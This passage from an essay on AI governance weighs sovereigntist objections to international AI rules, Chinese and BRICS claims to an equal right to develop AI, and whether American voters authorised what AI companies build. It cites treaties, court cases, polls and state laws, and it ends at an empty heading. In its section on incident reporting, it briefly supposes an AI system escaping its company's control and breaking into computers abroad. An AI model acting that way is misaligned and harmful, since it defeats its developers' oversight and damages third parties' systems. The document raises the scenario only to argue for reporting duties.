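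The fear of tyranny is mostly an argument about liberty rather than national self-determination, because an authority that controlled all the most powerful AI systems would be frightening whether it sat in Geneva or in Washington. One version of the argument does depend on having separate nations. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a single universal monarchy, which he thought would become a soulless despotism. With many states, people have somewhere to flee, and one government can resist another. This is a good reason to oppose a world regulator with command over everyone's AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose an office that collects reports. It is also a reason to worry about a few companies in one country pulling far ahead of the rest.

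Competition with China does not by itself justify refusing global AI rules. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". But a rule from Congress would slow only American companies, whereas a global rule might slow Chinese ones too, so fear of losing to China is a reason to prefer an enforceable global rule to a national one. Trump would presumably reply that nobody could enforce it on China, and he might be right, but that practical objection has little to do with who should govern Americans. His promise to win is also hard to reconcile with self-determination for other countries, because a race with one winner could leave the losers with much less control over their own future.

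Only the argument from accountability, then, could justify refusing a sensible rule just because an international body made it.

### The new sovereigntists

That argument is much older than AI. It belongs to new sovereigntism, the view that binding international rules and bodies threaten constitutional self-government. The American law professor Peter Spiro popularized the label in a hostile survey, *The New Sovereigntists* (2000), written when conservative scholars and officials were fighting agreements such as the International Criminal Court's statute and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He found three claims in their work: that international law was vague and intruded on domestic affairs, that the people who made it were unaccountable, and that the United States could opt out because it had the power, the legal right and perhaps even a constitutional duty to do so. Spiro thought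 that those making the last claim badly underestimated how much staying out would hurt a country in a globalized economy.

John Bolton, who later became Trump's national security adviser, wrote one of the movement's best-known essays, *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000). He divided Americans who cared about the subject into "Americanists" and "Globalists", and argued that global governance would deprive the United States of its constitutional autonomy and its citizens of control over policy. The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin defended the idea more fully in *Law Without Nations?* (2005), which holds that constitutional government needs a sovereign state. In his view, a constitution limits officials only if some final authority at home can hold them to it, and international bodies make it unclear who that authority is.

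The strongest version of the argument concerns voters' power to remove lawmakers. An American who dislikes a federal law can vote against the members of Congress who passed it, and a new Congress can repeal it. If an international body writes or interprets the rule, the same voter has no one to vote out. She would have to persuade most of the other member states or get her own country to withdraw. Sovereigntists worry most about the interpreters, who can give a treaty a meaning that the senators who approved it never imagined.

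In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American authorities had violated a treaty by failing to tell dozens of arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. It also ruled that American courts must review the convictions and sentences of 51 people. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes in 1969, so most voters in 2004 had no part in that decision, and they could not remove the judges.

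The aftermath is less alarming for a sovereigntist. In 2005 the Bush administration withdrew from the agreement that gave the court its jurisdiction. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to follow the ruling unless Congress made it domestic law. Congress did not, and Texas executed one of the men that August. The United States had breached its international obligations, but Americans and their institutions still decided what happened inside the country.

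### Replies from law and democratic theory

Lawyers usually begin their reply with the case of the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland. In March 1921 Germany refused to let it through the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that letting the cargo pass would violate its neutrality, because Poland and Soviet Russia had signed a peace treaty only days earlier and had not yet ratified it. The Treaty of Versailles, however, had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, and in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany. The judges held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising to do something, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty."

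The ruling makes it hard to describe every binding AI treaty as a sacrifice of self-determination, because a country exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to be bound. But refusing a treaty is also an exercise of sovereignty, so the ruling gives the United States no reason to sign one. The case is also an awkward model of free choice, since Germany signed at Versailles because the Allies were threatening to resume the war. A small country that accepts AI rules to keep its access to American chips might feel somewhat similar pressure. Consent is a better answer to the claim that treaties sacrifice self-determination when a country could realistically have refused, as the United States usually can.

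Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik make a bolder reply in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009). They argue that a good democracy does more than let elected politicians do as they please. It also restrains special interests, protects minorities and gives citizens reliable information to debate, and international institutions can help with all of these. Trade agreements, for example, can make it harder for one industry to win protection at consumers' expense. Democracies already give power to people whom voters cannot remove, including judges and central bankers.

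A sovereigntist could fairly answer that an American president nominates those judges and bankers, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can rewrite the laws they apply. Special interests can also capture an international body, possibly more easily than a national one, because fewer voters are watching. Keohane and his coauthors claim only that such bodies can improve democracy, so each proposal needs its own examination.

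UN officials and their supporters can reply that nobody has taken regulation away from states. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence, the Global Dialogue is a place to talk, and neither can bind a government. In September 2025, just after the UN created both, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, argued that people had misread American skepticism and that there was room for American leadership, according to Digital Watch.

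Kratsios's worry about drift has some basis. At that month's Security Council meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons within a year. The Council can bind every UN member, as it did in 2004 when, with strong American support, it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The United States can use its veto to stop the Council from imposing an AI rule on it, but Kenya has no veto and lacks that protection.

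### A binding duty to report AI incidents

These arguments are easier to judge against a specific rule. Suppose a treaty required every country that hosts frontier developers to report serious AI incidents within three days, such as an AI system escaping its company's control and breaking into computers abroad. The report would go to a small secretariat, which would pass it to the governments affected. The secretariat could not fine a company or stop it from training a model.

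The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent. It requires a state to tell others about an accident that might release radiation across its borders. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, after which the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days while fallout spread across Europe. The United States joined in 1988 under Ronald Reagan, who was not a globalist. The Trump administration might be harder to persuade, since in July 2025 it rejected changes to the World Health Organization's rules on health emergencies, partly on grounds of sovereignty.

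The treaty does fairly well on accountability. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, Congress would presumably have to pass a law making companies report, and voters could punish the politicians responsible. Its weak point is the word "serious", because if the secretariat could decide that a chatbot's political bias was a serious incident, Americans would have a duty that nobody they elected had accepted. The drafters could mostly solve this by defining incidents in the treaty, letting new definitions bind only the states that agreed to them, and allowing withdrawal on a year's notice. The nuclear convention also lets states opt out of its procedures for settling disputes, and the same provision in this treaty would keep foreign judges from interpreting it.

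The other arguments have less force here. Local knowledge is a reason to share reports, because a hospital in Nairobi cannot know what went wrong in a California laboratory unless somebody tells it. An office that receives reports but gives no orders poses little risk of tyranny, although Americans might reasonably object if reports exposed users' private conversations. Competition is a more serious concern. A detailed report could show China what an American model can do, or show criminals how to repeat an attack. A short first notice, with technical details going only to those who need them to protect themselves, would reduce this danger but not remove it. And if China concealed its own incidents, American companies would bear a burden that their Chinese rivals did not.

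The *Wimbledon* reply shows only that Americans would be exercising their sovereignty by joining. Keohane and his coauthors offer a further argument. Companies have an obvious interest in keeping embarrassing incidents quiet, and voters cannot hold anyone accountable for events they never hear about. Congress could force American companies to report incidents without a treaty, but it cannot by itself make other countries warn Americans. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* made the general point after Kratsios's 2025 speech, when it asked how closely guarded sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that began with an AI-designed weapon made abroad. Washington seems to accept some of this, since it has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

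The UN officials' reply is also sound, because each government would still write its own AI laws. The sovereigntist objection is therefore fairly weak against a carefully drafted duty to report. It is stronger against a global agency that licensed models and could expand its own powers, and the accountability argument would be a serious reason to refuse such an agency.

### The people who cannot vote in America

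If the United States stayed out and Congress passed an excellent reporting law of its own, companies would tell a federal agency about every incident, and voters could remove politicians who ignored the reports. Kratsios would have all the accountability he asked for, but Kenyans would hear about a danger to Kenya only if the agency chose to warn them.

His advice that other countries legislate for their own people is of limited help to them. Kenya's parliament can keep an American model out of Kenyan hospitals, but it cannot set safety conditions for a training run in Texas, and no statute will stop a pathogen from crossing the border. Foreign governments have some influence when they regulate American companies in their own markets, but Vance told them in Paris that America would not accept such regulation.

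The accountability argument can also be used against the country making it. If Americans should not live under rules made by people they cannot remove from power, Kenyans can reasonably ask why they should live with dangers created by people they have no power to remove. A defender can appeal to the all-subjected principle, since Congress does not order Kenyans to do anything. That may justify denying Kenyans a vote on American AI, but it does not show that Americans may endanger them. A senator who accepted a small risk to people abroad in return for jobs in her state would be fully accountable to her voters, who might reelect her for it.

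## China, BRICS and the claim to an equal right to develop AI, 2023–2026

Since 2023 the Chinese government has argued to countries with no vote in American elections that every state has an equal right to develop AI and should have an equal part in writing the international rules for it. Like Kratsios, Chinese officials appeal to sovereignty and each nation's freedom to choose its own path, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the UN.

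### The documents and their legal force

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made the first full statement of this claim in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry claimed "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, whatever its size, power or social system. The initiative was one government's proposal and was not binding on anyone, including China. By including every social system, it gives the right to states whether or not their people had any part in choosing the government.

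China then proposed a resolution on AI cooperation in the General Assembly, with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The Biden administration also supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) replaced "equal rights" with "equal opportunities", and used the phrase only in the preamble, next to respect for intellectual property. Nearly any government can endorse equal opportunities without changing a policy, but an equal right to develop AI would give a country grounds to complain when others blocked it. The rest of the resolution encourages and calls upon governments to act but doesn't require them to. It also excludes military AI.

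In July 2025, BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, held a summit in Rio de Janeiro. Its leaders declared that all countries must have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use" AI, according to TechAfrica News' *A Seat at the Table* (2025). Their statement, which was a political promise rather than a treaty, also said that global governance of AI must operate "under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". They wanted the UN to lead this governance, as Cardoso (2025) reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*.

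*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, comes closest to the language of self-determination. It says that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in AI and to choose whose AI products they use. China submitted the paper in July 2026 for discussion at a new UN body on information technology and security, so it does not bind anyone either. The body is the UN's first permanent forum for governments to discuss how states use such technology, according to the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026).

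President Xi Jinping made the case himself three times in 2026. In Shanghai in July, he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In New Delhi in September, he told BRICS leaders that international rules "must be written by all countries" (Xi 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*). At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump attacked globalist regulation, Xi asked more blandly for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology (Xi 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*).

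Besides making speeches, which create no law, China has founded an institution. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026).

### Three claims in one phrase

A government that claims a right to develop AI may want other countries to stop obstructing it, to help it, or not to impose their safety rules on it. The documents mix these claims and support some much more than others.

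| Text | Freedom from interference | Help and access | Immunity from others' safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023 Initiative | Opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | Aid for developing countries, open-source AI | Very little: suppliers must obey the laws of the countries they supply |
| UN General Assembly, 2024 | Only a "non-discriminatory business environment" | The main subject: money, training, technology transfer | None |
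| BRICS, 2025 | Respect for sovereignty | A right to benefit from AI | Some: governance under national frameworks |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026 position paper | Opposes monopolies and making countries take sides | Training and other support for developing countries | Some: no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others" |
| Xi, Shanghai speech, 2026 | Opposes "overstretching" national security | 5,000 training places over five years | None: wants consensus on global rules |

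The complaint about interference is largely about American export controls, which keep advanced chips out of China. It is legally weaker than it sounds, because the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the general rule against intervention. The court did find that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries, and it also ruled against the United States for arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbors. Under the ruling, a state may stop trading with another unless it has promised to continue.

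A foreign government that sabotaged a Chinese chip factory would violate China's rights, but one that refused to supply the factory usually would not. American rules are harder to defend when they stop a company in a third country from selling to China. The Daily Jagran (2026) noted that China has used the same kind of pressure with critical minerals and rare-earth processing.

Freedom from interference also does little for a country that has no chips, data centers or engineers. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI, and thinks self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries. If so, most countries need help before they can exercise the right to develop AI at all. But the General Assembly asked for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed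 terms", so the technology's owners may still refuse. Xi's 5,000 training places would give each of roughly 130 developing countries only about eight a year.

Help can also create dependence. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology. A Kenyan ministry that adopts these models to avoid relying on an American supplier may end up relying on a Chinese one.

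The documents give the least support to a claim of immunity from other countries' safety rules. China objects to rules that one country imposes on others, which leaves room for rules that countries make together. It also told AI suppliers in 2023 to "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they serve. On paper, a Chinese company in Nairobi would have to meet Kenyan safety standards, so on this point Beijing's text supports Kenyan self-determination more than Vance's Paris speech did. The same sentence would require a foreign company in China to follow Chinese censorship law, which may be part of the reason Beijing favors it.

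### The older law

The sovereign right to develop has a long history in UN debates about decolonization. In 1962 the General Assembly voted 87 to 2 for a resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Newly independent countries wanted control of mines and oil fields that foreign companies held under old concessions, and the resolution let them nationalize such property if they paid "appropriate compensation". The resolution was only a recommendation, but in 2005 the International Court of Justice treated the principle of permanent sovereignty as customary law.

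AI is not a natural resource, so the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources applies to it only by analogy, and the analogy doesn't help China much. A country's right to its own ore gives it no right to a neighbor's, so if advanced technology counts as national wealth, the United States may keep its chips at home. The principle does cover Chinese rare earths, but a World Trade Organization panel held in 2014 that China had to exercise its sovereignty over them within the trade rules it had accepted. The panel's reasoning resembles that of the judges in the *Wimbledon* case.

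The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development gives better support to the claim for help. It connects development with self-determination and calls on states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 146 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against, and it is not legally binding. China can cite the Declaration against Washington, but a Chinese citizen who wanted a say in AI policy could also cite it against the Communist Party. Under the Declaration, the right belongs to "every human person and all peoples", and governments must base development policy on their population's "active, free and meaningful participation".

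The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because it concerns a dangerous technology and binds its members. Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and gives them a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. But they must exercise the right to develop in conformity with Articles I and II. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and under Article III they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

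The inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, but not that reactors are safe, which the treaty leaves to each state. An AI agreement that worked the same way might catch a government that turned a civilian model into a weapon but miss a company that accidentally lost control of its model.

India's history shows why nuclear suppliers wanted conditions on their exports. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts what its members sell. Chinese diplomats condemn exclusive groups of this kind in AI, but China joined this one in 2004, and in 2016 it opposed admitting India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China evidently accepts that some technologies are dangerous enough to justify an exclusive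 group.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model of equality. It lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections that other members must accept. India has long refused to sign it for this reason. An AI treaty that inspected Kenya and Brazil but not American and Chinese companies would be unfair in the same way. A fair treaty would begin by inspecting the leading developers, since their systems are the most capable.

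### A seat at the table

Xi uses self-determination to argue for including governments in decisions about AI, whereas Kratsios uses it to keep foreigners out. In its 2023 Initiative, the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and called for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. Here sovereign equality is an argument for having a say, much as it was for the Bolivians downwind of Peru's factories.

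The United States and China disagreed over this at the Security Council in September 2026. Kratsios rejected global governance, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said AI should not become a game for rich countries, dpa-AFX reported. A Kenyan diplomat might well find Fu's speech more attractive, because Kenya has no vote in Congress and China was at least offering it a place in the talks where governments wrote the rules.

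China gives up fairly little by making this offer, though. Xi asks for a "consensus-based" framework, and if consensus means everyone has to agree, either China or the United States could block any rule Kenya proposed. China also has a veto in the Security Council. In 2016, it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against most of its claims in the South China Sea. The American response to the consular case was similar, and both episodes give a small country little reason to expect a great power to obey an AI rule it dislikes.

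Giving a government a seat may also leave a people unrepresented. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, its minority languages and the traditional characters that mainland China no longer uses. She doubts that Beijing would support this, despite its frequent calls for respect for other cultures. If political cooperation makes a people, as Stilz holds, Taiwan has a strong claim to choose its own technological path. Beijing would deny that claim, because China's version of the right applies to countries and Beijing does not recognize Taiwan as one.

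### India's position

India's position is somewhere between Beijing's and Washington's. It agrees with China about representation. After the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said the Global South must take an equal part in future technologies and in making the rules for them, according to Prothom Alo's *যৌথ ঘোষণাপত্রে কী থাকছে* (2026). But The Daily Jagran describes India as preferring flexible governance that adapts to local needs over strict, uniform international rules.

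India is also wary of relying on any other country. The summit's declaration called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access* (2026), and India is spending public money on Indian models and computing power. At the summit, Xi proposed a China-led open-source AI community for BRICS and a shared cloud platform. The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* found that the declaration mentions neither.

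ETV Bharat read the omission as a sign that India and the United Arab Emirates had not fully embraced China's vision. That may be right, but the omission is weak evidence for it, because the leaders adopted the declaration on September 12, the day before Xi's speech. China chairs BRICS in 2027 and can raise the idea again, and India's response then should be better evidence of its view.

### Equal rights and catastrophic risk

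An equal right to develop AI would let China build whatever the United States may build, but it does not settle what either may build. The two countries would be equal whether both or neither were allowed to release a model that helps novices make pathogens, but people in other countries, such as Kenya, would be much safer if neither were.

China could reply that a limit on AI development adopted now would favor whoever is already ahead. This is a fair objection to a rule that let American companies keep a dangerous model and forbade Chinese companies to train one. But that unfairness would be between China and the United States, and applying the limit to both countries would remedy it. Kenyans would be exposed to both models, and they have not given China permission to match the United States by building its own.

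The Chinese documents do not claim a right to impose such risks. The 2023 Initiative calls for testing according to risk and for AI that "always remains under human control", and the 2026 position paper calls for global standards for assessing the risks of large models. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's collection that this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, though she doubts he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. Xi also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". He presumably meant American chip controls, but the principle applies equally to a Chinese company that endangers people abroad.

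These commitments are vague on points where the nuclear treaty is fairly precise. Neither ministry document specifies who would test a model, whether foreigners could see the results, or what would happen to a model that failed. The Initiative calls only for major countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Until somebody fills these gaps, the equal right to develop AI lacks the conditions that make Article IV tolerable to a country's neighbors. A state could reasonably cite equality to refuse conditions that its rivals escape, but not conditions that apply to everyone.

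### Can the export of open models be a domestic choice?

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so anyone can download those models and run them on their own machines. A defender of the practice can argue that it coerces nobody, because the company decides what to publish, under Chinese law, and a Kenyan hospital, for example, decides whether to use it.

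This arrangement may best respect the hospital's self-determination. In June 2026 the American government moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company suspended access worldwide, according to a Reuters report cited in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. No government can cut off access in this way to a model already on a computer in Nairobi. The hospital can also adapt the model to Swahili without asking anyone.

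However, the hospital can consent only for itself. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads the same model and uses it to attack a Tanzanian bank. Even if Tanzania had banned the model, the ban would make no difference. Here, exporting open models conflicts with China's own rule that suppliers must obey the laws of the countries they supply. A company that runs a model on its own servers can try to block users in a country that forbids it, but once it has published the weights, it cannot control where copies go or recall them if a serious danger is discovered later.

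If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another open one changes little, and treating the release as a domestic business decision does little harm. The self-determination defense gets weaker as the models improve. Schaefer notes that the risks of releasing models grow with their power, and she expects more testing before release and stricter Chinese rules on what companies may publish.

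Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to some open models, though she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or keeping Chinese know-how at home. Either way, China would be withholding technology from other countries on grounds it chose itself, as it accuses the United States of doing. China could reasonably argue that exposure to a dangerous model may harm a country far more than missing the opportunity to use it. But Washington could make the same argument for at least some of its own controls.

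## Whether the American public chose what its AI companies build

In the United States, private companies decide which AI models to train and when to release them. Kratsios defends American independence by pointing to the people's representatives, but neither voters nor members of Congress decided to build any of those models. The self-determination defense applies to a company's decision only if that decision is also in some way the public's.

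### How a company's decision could be a people's choice

The most direct way for a public to choose what its companies build is through a law. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors, provided they had a federal license. Its members knew they were allowing something dangerous, and they gave a public body the power to refuse licenses. Plenty of Americans disliked nuclear power, but a reactor built under that act was in a fair sense something the country had chosen. For a law to count as a public choice, it has to deal with the dangerous activity itself, come from people whom voters can remove, and leave a public authority able to say no. Silence from Congress doesn't count, and American courts usually treat it as poor evidence of what Congress wants, because members fail to act for many different reasons.

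The public might also accept AI development without voting on it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons asked when silence amounts to consent. In his example, a chairman moves the next board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have consented because they know he is asking, have time to speak, and can object easily and without much harm to themselves. By that standard, the public accepts a risk from AI only if people know about it, have a practical way to stop it, and have time to do so before the harm occurs.

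Finally, a people can choose to leave some decisions to private individuals. Americans don't vote on which novels to publish, because they have chosen to protect a free press. A defender could argue that they have chosen to protect business in the same way, but this works only if the freedom they chose extends to the danger in question. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), which upheld a state's power to fix the price of milk, the Supreme Court held that the use of property should normally be free of government interference, but that "neither property rights nor contract rights are absolute". American economic freedom therefore easily covers what a company charges for its chatbot, but it covers a model that might help someone make a pathogen only as long as legislators leave the matter alone. The argument then depends on whether legislators could have intervened.

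### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* are large surveys that asked about the speed of AI development. A 2025 Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and Fox News' survey of registered voters, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), asked about rules for AI. The most detailed questions come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), but the institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

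| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter about right |
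| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | National sample of adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% as quickly as possible |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% protecting the public, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
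| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: no company should build AI smarter than humans without first showing that people can control it | 82% agree |

The answers about speed are fairly stable. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent said AI was moving "too fast," according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share worried about speed was nearly the same in the Pew and AP-NORC results, even though 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure and almost everyone in AP-NORC's picked one of the three speeds. People without a firm view may tend to choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer.

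Answers about policy depend much more on the wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked about banning a local data center, 57 percent wanted the ban if the alternative was a data center built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Voters also preferred mandatory standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 percent to 21. But in the same poll, they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, by 63 percent to 17.

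The question about smarter-than-human AI probably overstates how many people would stop it, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentions no downside. The result is good evidence that Americans want such systems under control, but only about a fifth chose a ban when they could choose standards instead.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter rules when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. Yet 79 percent of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and to develop it faster than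 China. Both wishes are reasonable, but a government may not be able to satisfy both.

In Pew's survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. People who distrust regulators still seem to want regulation, since 80 percent of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supported giving the federal government power to block a risky system.

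### Votes on data centers

Elections are better evidence than polls because they have consequences. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers in the November 2026 elections. By one count it cites, they sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor.

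The election was about more than AI. CBS News (2026) called it a referendum on Trump, and its exit polls found widespread anger about the economy. People also oppose data centers for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models, such as higher electricity bills.

The local votes do show that Americans can refuse part of the AI industry. A data center needs land and permits, so a town in Ohio can keep one out. But the town can't stop a training run in another state, and the company may build elsewhere. By Simmons's standard, residents who allow a data center may have consented to the building, but they haven't consented to any model a company later trains in it.

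### What legislatures have done

Some state legislatures have passed laws on AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The California and New York laws reflect a public choice to require disclosure, but requiring companies to disclose what they do is far from authorizing it.

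Congress has not passed a comparable law, and much federal effort has gone into restraining the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denying some broadband funds to states whose laws his administration considered "onerous". A House draft from June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to preserve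 stricter state laws.

Industry groups argue that companies need one national rule. Americans as a whole are also a people, so an act of Congress that replaced California's law would have at least as good a claim to be the people's choice as the state law does. But Congress has passed no such act, and only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI.

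In Utah the administration opposed the kind of lawmaking that Kratsios recommended to other countries. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's senators were free to ignore the letter, so the outcome was still partly their choice. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

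### The White House Accord and the developers' own view

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that Mark Zuckerberg described this committee as each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that violates the accord.

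An elected president signed the accord, so it has some democratic backing. But it fails the test for authorization by law, because Congress did not pass it and it gives no official the power to refuse a dangerous model. The companies still decide how much risk to take.

Six days before the accord, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" if AI is to be democratic, according to The Indian Express. He wanted "governments accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions. Yet Görgen reports that Altman had told his employees that AI companies would have to create a planned standards body without the government. He may have thought that Washington would not act in time, but a body set up by the companies would not make their decisions democratic.

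Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI development with the early nuclear industry. They draw on the engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a figure that voters and legislators could debate. Khlaaf and West contend that AI companies now set the acceptable risk themselves and use competition with China to justify it. Their account is somewhat generous to early nuclear oversight, because until the 1970s a single federal agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. They are mainly concerned with military AI, but their objection applies equally to civilian models.

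Many people inside the industry have also raised concerns about its pace. Over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and some company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Nobody elected these people, so they cannot consent or refuse on the public's behalf, but their concern makes it hard to dismiss worry about speed as ignorance of the technology.

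### Declining to act and being unable to act in time

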